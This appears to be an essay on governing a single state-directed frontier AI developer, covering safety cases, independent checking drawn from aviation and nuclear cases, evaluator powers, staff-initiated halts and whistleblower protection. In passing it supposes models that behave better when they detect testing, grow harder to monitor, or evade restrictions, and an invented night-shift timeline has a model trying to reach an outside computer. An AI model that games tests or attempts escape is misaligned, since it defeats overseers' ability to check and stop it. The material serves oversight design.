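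The closest parallel in aviation is software. Regulators require more thorough development and checking of software where a mistake would be worse. They don't ask for the probability that a flight-control program contains a fatal mistake, because no one knows how to calculate it. Engineers can compare such a program with a written specification of what each part should do, but a frontier model has no such specification.

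AI companies mostly define their thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Two sensible people could easily disagree about which level a model has reached.

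On 1 December InfoCom reported a newer OpenAI proposal that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each agreed capability threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through reinforcement learning without reaching the next threshold.

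Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts disagree enormously about the risks, but she still wants the board to set numerical limits, with a stricter one for irreversible loss of control. Suppose the limit for one gate is 1 in 1,000, and three forecasters put the risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 270, which exceeds the limit. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1 in 2,150, which is within it. A board that used such estimates should choose its averaging method before seeing them. It should also ask the forecasters for predictions that can soon be checked, such as the number of serious monitoring alerts in the next three months, so that it can learn whose judgement to trust.

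She also doubts that anyone can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She would still require one, so she concludes that the project will probably have to pause. This is the most demanding part of her proposal. A government that merged its developers to stay ahead of China will be tempted to accept a weaker case if its lead shrinks. If it accepts one, the board should at least record what the case is missing.

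### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer isolates the model, and how the developer monitors what the model does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a threshold at which they block the model.

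In the review that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague of those who wrote the safety case writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a flaw that could undermine the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the developer starts a procedure to pause every run that depends on the case.

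This is stricter than OpenAI's earlier process under its *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the leadership reject an advisory group's recommendations. It also goes further than the assessments OpenAI makes to comply with Californian and European law. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, those assessments cover models the company has released, and internal models only in some cases.

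The September guidelines cover RL training but not the later use of the model. OpenAI partly filled that gap in November, when it said a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. These are a company's promises about its own conduct, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

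A legislature could copy the dissent report and the individual vetoes almost unchanged for a single state-directed developer. But the senior leaders who hold the vetoes all work for the developer, so the board should still vote after they approve.

### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend that developers use safety cases to check whether a system meets the thresholds in their own safety policies. Critics think the method itself encourages bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather they tried to show how it could be unsafe.

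A safety case can miss serious dangers when the people preparing it already assume the system is safe. In September 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe after more than 30 years of service, and that the case had missed the main dangers. A developer whose model has behaved well for a year could easily make the same mistake.

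Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would start from the danger. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks authors to search for possible defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one. OpenAI's dissent report gives the same job to someone who didn't write the case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also recommends keeping safety cases for frontier AI, but rethinking their foundations.

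*Safety cases for frontier AI* defends safety cases more generally, arguing that an explicit argument is easier to attack than an unstated one. It also argues that safety cases are flexible, since developers can change their methods as the technology changes. A fixed list of tests would give the developer less room to persuade the board, but it would soon go out of date, and the developer could train its models to pass. A board would do better to set a few compulsory tests that no argument can replace and require a safety case for everything else. In *Safety Cases*, the institute's own researchers, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, list open questions about both method and implementation.

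A dissent report also depends on its writer being willing to be harsh. Within about two weeks of publishing its proposal, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety-case programme, and Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. In their letter they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff at a country's only developer would have even more reason to be careful about what they wrote, because they would have few other places to do the same work. The board should be able to commission a second dissent report from someone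 the developer can't dismiss.

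## Keeping the safety check independent of the developer

A dissent report is worth little if the developer can dismiss whoever writes it, and the same is true of any other safety check. Most organisations describe their checkers as independent, so a government needs a stricter definition. Five tests cover most of what matters:

- separate command: the checkers answer to someone who isn't responsible for delivering the model;
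- separate budget: their money doesn't come from the developer, or from officials who lose out if the model is late;
- own experts: they employ people who could find a fault that the developer had missed;
- direct access: they can examine the models, data and computers themselves;
- power to refuse: the work can't go ahead without their consent.

Failing one test can make the others almost worthless. Suppose the developer's reviewers miss one dangerous fault in ten, and outside reviewers who examined the model themselves would miss one in five. If the two groups make unrelated mistakes, only one fault in 50 gets past both. But if the outsiders only read the developer's report, they can't find anything it leaves out, so one fault in ten gets past both groups, however good the outsiders are.

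### Why regulators delegate

Most regulators lack the staff to check everything, so they delegate part of the checking to the organisation they supervise. This is reasonable because the company's engineers know the design best and are already on site, and the government doesn't have to match their pay. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate because it gives them a pool of expertise, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

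Delegating safety checks to the company saves money immediately, but officials who stop doing difficult checks gradually lose the skill to tell whether someone else has done them well. When the next hard question comes up, the company is better placed to answer it, so the regulator delegates that too.

A regulator that depends on the company it oversees may end up serving that company's interests, which economists call regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, for example when officials favor a company because they hope to work there one day.

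A single AI developer would probably be very good at capturing its regulator, even without trying, because it would be the only domestic employer for anyone who wanted to build frontier models.

### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of delegation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. The MAX updated an aircraft first certified in 1967. It had new engines and might not have met the handling rules without extra software, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

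On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. MCAS had activated on both flights.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the flight controls. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals, and of the findings that the design met the rules, to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The FAA office that supervised this unit also did the certification work the FAA had kept. The team thought staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and it found that some of the office's engineers had limited experience of important technical aspects.

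Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, but during development it extended the system to low speeds and made it much more aggressive without updating all the certification documents. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it arrived in fragments and went to groups that weren't in contact with each other. Courthouse News, citing a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reported that government staff involved in flight tests knew about changes to the system while the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed didn't fully understand the system either.

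One of the mistakes was an assumption about people. Boeing expected pilots to respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move:

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome that much. The four-second reaction time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know a fault is coming. The review team found no study that supported the guidance, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots reacted much more slowly. Experts in human behaviour from outside Boeing might have challenged the assumption, but the FAA had very few on its certification staff.

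The team believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special review. That review would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

The official reviews disagree about how much to blame delegation itself. The international team said that delegating a lot of work doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, though it also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit didn't give its staff enough independence.

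The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but its best argument isn't partisan. It argues that the rules are flawed if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in less than five months.

Boeing's unit did not have a separate command or budget, because Boeing employed its members. The FAA had both and could have refused to certify the aircraft. But it was short of experts and, in practice, had poor access to information about the system that mattered most, so it had no reason to refuse.

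### Delegation since the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the people who act for it inside a company, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.

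Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations for reform were still open in June 2026. One is that the FAA should change its rule for updated versions of older aircraft so that the rule deals properly with new technology.

The FAA has also returned some work to Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate, which is separate from whether the design is safe. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks, as FAA (2025) had announced. Inspectors found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, according to FAA (2026), so from 20 July 2026 Boeing could again issue certificates for all its new MAX and 787 aircraft.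 The company's broader authority to act for the FAA runs for three years from May 2025.

Taking turns with a company on inspections is a good way for officials to test it, because they can see whether it finds fewer faults when it checks itself. A government supervising an AI developer could do the same with routine work, such as reviewing alerts from the systems that monitor a model in use. The method is much less useful for rare decisions, since a developer may train only a few frontier models a year. It can also miss design flaws. Officials who inspected finished aircraft on alternate weeks wouldn't have discovered that MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was badly designed.

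In aviation, other regulators can act when the main one hesitates. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later. A secret national AI project would probably have no such backup unless its government gave an ally's experts access.

### Nuclear contractors that grade themselves

The US Department of Energy's contractors check their own work through what the department calls a contractor assurance system, and officials use the results to decide where to inspect. This can prevent a lot of unnecessary inspection, but only if officials know whether the contractor's system works.

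In its August 2026 study of three clean-up contracts, GAO found that officials often didn't know whether the contractors' systems were effective. The offices supervising contractors at Hanford, in Washington state, and in Idaho had rated the systems effective without defining "effective" or setting criteria. Officials at Los Alamos had reached no conclusion.

The Hanford contractor had meanwhile reviewed a sample of 33 issues from its two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, or nearly 40 percent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 56 percent, even if the contractor chose the sample at random. Even 23 percent would be bad for problems that serious. The contractor deserves slight credit because the figure comes from its own review.

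The Idaho contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months, in which workers, for example, ignored radiation boundaries or forgot to wear the devices that measure their exposure. An official there pointed out that this could mean the assurance system had worked, because it exposed the pattern, or had failed, because the problem happened 15 times first. Nobody could say which because there was no definition of success.

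These sites aren't unusual. In 2024 the department's independent assessment office examined a representative sample of about 4,000 issues at nine sites and found that contractors had managed 25 percent of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements, lessons or suggestions, and so fixed them late or not at all. An AI developer could easily do the same, for example by recording an agent's attempt to get around a restriction as a "suggestion for better prompts".

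Information also disappeared on its way to headquarters. The Hanford contractor identified 2,734 issues in fiscal year 2024, and the local federal office tracked 346 for that contractor. Headquarters tracked only 24 issues from the whole Hanford site in 2024 and 2025 combined. Some filtering is necessary because senior officials can't read thousands of reports, but headquarters couldn't explain how it chose which issues to track. Headquarters also didn't know about Idaho's 15 events, although local officials said they had sent them in a quarterly report.

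Headquarters had not carried out its planned assessments of the local offices since 2020. Officials are short of staff, so they nevertheless expect to rely more on contractors' self-checking. When a regulator delegates to save money, the shortage that led it to delegate also prevents it from checking whether delegation is working.

Hanford did make one improvement in 2022, when its federal office required the site's contractors to use the same categories for many of their problems so that officials could compare them. A government with only one AI developer could copy this by making separate teams report faults in the same way, though the teams would still be under the same management.

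### A nuclear safety board with no power to refuse

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had warned in 2022 that the Department of Energy relied on contractors' systems without consistent, documented criteria for judging them. The department agreed that it needed updated criteria. In January 2026, headquarters officials in the clean-up programme told the Government Accountability Office that they knew of no concrete action to write them.

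The board does well on several of the five tests. It has its own chain of command and experts, gets its money from Congress, and keeps inspectors at major sites. It can investigate, hold hearings and demand documents. If it finds an imminent or severe threat, it sends its recommendation to the president as well as the energy secretary. But it can't fine anyone or stop work, so its influence comes mostly from making the secretary answer in public.

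In 2018 the department also issued an order that narrowed which facilities and information the board could see. Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right of access. This is another reason to give AI inspectors access by statute.

A government can also weaken a board like this without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty. In 2025 the board had only two of its five members, one short of a quorum. The law creating an AI board could reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors take office.

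### What the Columbia board wanted for NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without destroying one, so NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

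The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. Shuttle managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements, while the safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. So a manager who was behind schedule could decide that a rule didn't apply.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and have the sole right to waive them. It would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a body that sets the conditions for each approval gate, because the power to refuse approval has little effect if the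 developer can relax those conditions.

NASA created technical authorities for engineering and safety, though it changed the arrangement several times. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its safety chief both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right. The objections were on the record and everyone knew who had made the decision, which was a considerable improvement on 2003, although the administrator could still overrule a refusal to launch.

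### Why Naval Reactors is an exception

The Columbia board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, the programme that builds and supervises the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The record of Naval Reactors suggests that a safety check does not always have to be separate from the developer. The admiral who has to deliver the reactors also decides whether they are safe, and Congress excluded his programme from the nuclear safety board's authority. Yet its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and the programme says none has had an accident or released radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

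The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews Naval Reactors' new reactor designs, but only as an adviser. The programme is also separate from its main customer, the commanders who want ships at sea, so it can resist their pressure.

Some of the other conditions at Naval Reactors would be fairly easy to copy. The director serves for eight years, long enough to live with the results of a decision. Naval Reactors is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so nobody can leave a bad design for another department to deal with. Its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters. An AI developer could have a safety director who serves a similar term, is responsible for each model from the first training plan to the deletion of its weights, and has inspectors on every team. After the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals, though, Congress might not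 be able to stop the president from firing that director.

The programme also has a strong culture of technical discipline, which is harder to copy. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it for more than 30 years, personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. Its managers encourage dissenting opinions. The Columbia board noted that they had trained thousands of their people on the lessons of the *Challenger* disaster, which NASA itself had largely failed to learn. A new AI organisation could adopt the same training quickly, but it would take years to find out whether its staff had absorbed it.

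Naval reactors are easier to check than frontier AI. Almost all American naval reactors since the 1950s have been of the same basic type, cooled by pressurised water. Engineers change the design slowly and can measure temperature, pressure and radiation directly. A frontier developer tries to build something new each year, and its model, unlike a reactor, may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

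A serious accident could close foreign ports to the nuclear fleet, so the Navy has a selfish reason to let the programme be strict. A government that feared losing an AI race might instead feel pressure to make its safety checks more lenient.

Even Naval Reactors has missed misconduct among its own people. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams that qualified them as instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina, and investigators believed the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The programme's reactor safety record is still excellent, but it is a single case that people cite because it is so good. Boeing's unit and the clean-up contractors also checked themselves. A government designing an AI regulator should expect self-regulation to work closer to the average than to the best case.

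Another Navy programme, SUBSAFE, may be a better model. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It divides authority among a manager who delivers the submarine, engineers who control the technical requirements, and auditors who check the evidence. The manager can't overrule the others on safety requirements. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. An AI developer could adopt this division of authority without waiting for its technology to stabilize.

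### How AI evaluators score in 2026

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the department for science and technology. Private auditors will soon become more important because the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire them by 31 December.

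| Test | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | Private auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate command | From the companies, but not from ministers who promote AI | The same | Separate firms, but the company usually chooses them |
| Separate budget | Public money | Public money | The company usually pays |
| Own experts | A small team | A larger team | Very few qualified people |
| Direct access | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | Whatever the contract allows |
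| Power to refuse | None | None | They can withhold approval, but not stop the work |

Neither public body is a regulator. Companies have often chosen to let them test models before release, but a company that dislikes the results can usually release the model anyway. It could also give the evaluators less access next time, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. If a government took over the only developer, the public evaluators would lose much of their independence, because the same ministers would direct both them and the developer.

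A private auditor whom the developer hires and pays has a conflict of interest, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation. The usual remedies are to rotate auditors and have someone other than the developer choose them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids part of the conflict by not taking payment from companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

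Khan also questions whether the United States needs private auditors. Governments normally certify private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but only about five companies build frontier models. Officials could assess those companies themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently. The argument is even stronger for a country with a single developer, where a private auditor would have only one possible frontier AI client.

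The government would still need qualified people to do the checking. Khan expects it to hire from the AI companies, and recommends rules that keep new officials away from decisions about their former employers. If there were only one developer, such a rule might exclude most of the staff. A government could hire and train its evaluators before a merger, while they can still come from several companies, and pay them well enough to stay. Money may be a serious limit. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks expert salaries and classified computing facilities will be harder to afford than the tests.

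### An evaluation that can't block a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes making some of this compulsory. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block the model. The company would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

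Khan argues that an evaluator with no power to block a release would work more like a well-funded team of government testers, combined with a duty of disclosure. She accepts that this is adequate for most risks, and sees some merit in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. For the worst risks, though, publicity and lawsuits would come too late, since neither can undo a catastrophe.

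Khan is more worried about the deadline. If CAISI didn't finish in time, even for lack of staff or computing power, the company could release the model without penalty. The rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work, and anyone who wanted weaker supervision would only have to cut CAISI's budget. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems like the least a government should accept from a developer it controls.

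OpenAI's blueprint focuses on public release, but a state-directed developer might never release its models publicly. OpenAI also wants regular outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, but these would only inform policymakers and could not stop a model from being developed or used.

Whoever designs the tests will have a lot of influence too. Under the blueprint, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and would rely partly on the developers' measurements. Khan warns that a law based on industry-designed measures would in effect be industry's law. She would let companies contribute, but have the public body publish its methods, get others to validate them, and write the final version itself.

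Anthropic made a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, it wants testing like the FAA's, with the government able to block or reverse a release that failed. For safety-critical models this is better than an evaluator who can only advise, but the FAA had the power to block the 737 MAX and certified it anyway. An AI evaluator would also need its own engineers inside the developer while a model is still changing. They should be able to test any version themselves, and the developer should have to tell them whenever it gives a system a new purpose or more power than it had when they last examined it.

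## Reporting danger and stopping work

Even inspectors inside the developer will see only part of what happens there, so a supervisor also depends on the engineers who work with a model every day. Those engineers need to know what to report and how to stop work while someone investigates their concern.

### Three triggers for a report

Hastings-Woodhouse would make technical teams report a model's test results:

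- at fixed intervals, such as every quarter;
- whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount;
- whenever a model shows a capability on a list that the project drew up in advance.

If the developer's effective compute grows steadily at ten times a year, a report triggered by every doubling will arrive about every 3.6 months, so the compute trigger adds little to a quarterly calendar. But growth is rarely that steady. A new data centre could double the developer's compute two weeks after a quarterly report, and the compute trigger would then require another report before the next quarterly one. The quarterly reports cover models that have become more dangerous without any extra compute, perhaps because engineers gave them better tools. The capability trigger responds most directly to danger, but only if the capability is on the list and somebody tests for it.

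It is hard to specify which safety tests developers must run and which scores should require a response. President Biden's 2023 order on AI did not tell developers which tests to run. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies' own policies in 2025, only xAI's named the tests the company would use, but it had not decided which scores would require a response. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developing better tests will take a lot of research, and would set very cautious thresholds in the meantime.

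She would also set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the one for stopping work. If testers measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, they might report the capability at 10 percent and stop work at 40 percent. The gap gives officials time to prepare, unless the success rate jumps from 5 to 50 percent between two tests.

A government should probably require the developer to report incidents as well as new capabilities, because an agent can break out of a test using only skills that everyone already knew it had.

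Scheduled reports can go out as ordinary scorecards, but warnings of sudden danger need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse models this route on CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, which prevents managers from softening it on the way up. An AI project would have to let contractors' staff write messages too.

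### A halt from below or above

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run immediately. The employee would go to one designated contact, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as the contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need more senior approval.

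The president could also order work to stop immediately, for example during a diplomatic crisis that the engineers knew nothing about. The data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so the president couldn't switch it off remotely and would have to send the order through the same contact.

The following example shows how an alarm might unfold. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a written justification within an hour and escalation to the board within several more hours, but the other details are invented.

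- **02:10.** An engineer on the night shift sees that a model in training has tried to contact a computer outside its test environment. She can't tell whether this is a software fault.
- **02:15.** She calls the contact, who stops the run without judging whether she is right. Staff save the model's current state, so the project loses very little training.
- **03:10.** She sends a short explanation to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. They find two similar attempts in the previous day's records and extend the halt.
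- **06:00.** The board and a senior official in the executive branch receive the evidence. Security staff start checking whether any weights have left the building.
- **10:00.** Engineers repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system, and the model tries to get out in three of 20 attempts.
- **14:00.** The board extends the halt until the developer presents a new safety case.

If the teams had found a faulty test at 03:10, they could have restarted the run within minutes.

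Relying on one contact is risky, because that person could be asleep or unwilling to act. The contact should have a deputy, and the training run should stop automatically if neither answers within five minutes. The halt should also cover every other job that uses the same model, because stopping its training does not stop copies that staff are already using elsewhere.

### False alarms, sabotage and delay

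Suppose a training run costs $1 billion over 100 days, or about $420,000 an hour. A one-hour halt that might prevent $10 billion of harm is worth its cost if the chance of preventing that harm is at least 1 in 24,000. A two-week halt costs $140 million, so the chance must be at least about 1 in 71. This is a good reason to let a junior engineer stop the run on a suspicion but ask for much better evidence before extending the halt.

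Officials who fear losing a race will value the lost time at far more than the cost of idle chips. But even if they value it at 100 times as much, the one-hour halt is worthwhile if there is at least a 1 in 240 chance that the reported danger is real.

Sabotage is a more serious objection. A foreign agent on the staff could raise an alarm every hour and stop the project for a whole day. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting employees request a halt but not order one, with the compliance or risk team quickly reviewing each request. That would protect better against saboteurs, but it would be too slow if an AI system could escape control within minutes. She regards such a rapid escape as speculative but hard to rule out. A compromise is to let each employee stop a run alone once, but require a colleague's agreement for a second halt within the same month.

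Too few alarms may be a bigger problem than too many. Hastings-Woodhouse points to aviation, where airlines began training junior crew to speak up after several fatal accidents in the 1970s, and to Toyota, where anyone on a production line can stop it by pulling a cord. But Toyota's workers get plenty of practice and can usually see the defect, while an AI engineer might face one ambiguous alarm in a career, under pressure from a minister who is waiting for the model. Regular drills would give engineers some of that practice. If a large project has gone a year without a halt, its supervisor should find out whether staff are afraid to call one.

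American law gives employees little help in stopping dangerous work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that she reasonably fears could kill or seriously injure her. That right doesn't let her stop everybody else's work, so a statute or the developer's contract would have to grant that power.

The US government has tried ordering a limited form of halt. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The controls restricted access to finished models, which is easier for officials to observe than a training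 run.

Two bills from July would create clearer powers over private companies. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain ways to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, so the secretary's power would add little if the president directed the developer and could already order it to stop.

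### A procedure for technical disagreement

Many safety disputes aren't emergencies. An engineer may think that the project's tests are too weak or that managers have misread a result. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels meant only for telling leaders about a disagreement from those meant for resolving it, and she wants the AI project to have the second kind. Her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for "differing professional opinions".

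The rules in NRC (2023) apply to positions the agency has already adopted, while a separate process covers drafts. An employee normally raises a concern with managers first. If that fails, she submits a written objection that explains what is wrong, what could result and what the agency should do instead.

A panel of three then reviews the objection. One member normally comes from a list the objector can supply, and the chair usually comes from a different office. No member should have authority over the objector, and the panel isn't supposed to consider her motives or qualifications. The panel first agrees with her on a summary of the dispute, so it can't answer an easier question than the one she asked.

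An objector who wants to hide her identity can ask a manager or the programme's administrator to represent her and pass messages between her and the panel. At least one person therefore knows who she is, and the agency warns that it can't always protect her name. Fully anonymous objections go through another process.

The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, which is odd because it means judging their own office's work. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's most senior manager, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. Contractors' staff can file an objection but can't appeal. An AI project that copied this rule might deny most of its engineers an appeal, because most of them might work for contractors.

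The procedure is also slow. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77. With the 15 days allowed for filing the appeal, the full process would take about ten and a half months. Urgent cases can move faster, but the objector still has to carry out the decision she disputes.

A case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows why staff objections need quick decisions. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test, and the licence allowed the reactor to run for only ten days without it. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and NRC staff formally objected when the agency agreed (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). At the agency's current target pace, deciding that objection would take about three times as long as the 62 days the reactor was to run with one generator.

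Hearing dissent takes time away from other work. A report on the agency's culture by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommends hearing different views without spending disproportionate effort on them. An AI project could probably save the most time by sorting objections by urgency. If the disputed decision would let a model do something irreversible, the project should wait for the panel's review, which might be limited to a week. Reviews of other objections could take months. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using the internal audit team as the panel, but someone who didn't make the original decision should make the final one.

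### What the law protects

An internal channel is of little use to employees who expect to lose their jobs for using it. The main American protection for contractors' staff, 41 U.S.C. 4712, bars employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The SBA's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* lists these as a breach of the law related to a federal contract, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The statute protects reports to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager at her company, among others, but not reports to journalists.

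The words "substantial and specific" are hard to apply to AI risks. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court interpreted the same phrase in the law for government employees by asking how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer who reports a cracked pipe can answer all three questions, but one who thinks there is perhaps a 2 percent chance that next year's model will deceive its testers can't say when the harm would happen or to whom, even if she can describe a serious one. Her colleagues might also put the chance at 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

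Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover the engineer, but also many other people with access to secrets. It would be sensible to apply this broader test only to reports made to people with security clearance, such as the board, the auditors and members of certain congressional committees.

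A secret project might fall outside the statute. The 2014 text published by Justia doesn't cover intelligence agencies, or reports by their contractors' staff about an intelligence agency's activities. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, gives those employees some protection, but the president is responsible for enforcing it. If the National Security Agency ran the AI project, an employee who reported the president's misuse of a model would have to rely on the president for protection.

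It is also unclear whether the law protects someone who uses a dissent channel. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, has called the question "untested". Congress could settle this by naming the channel in the statute.

### Whistleblower bills in 2026

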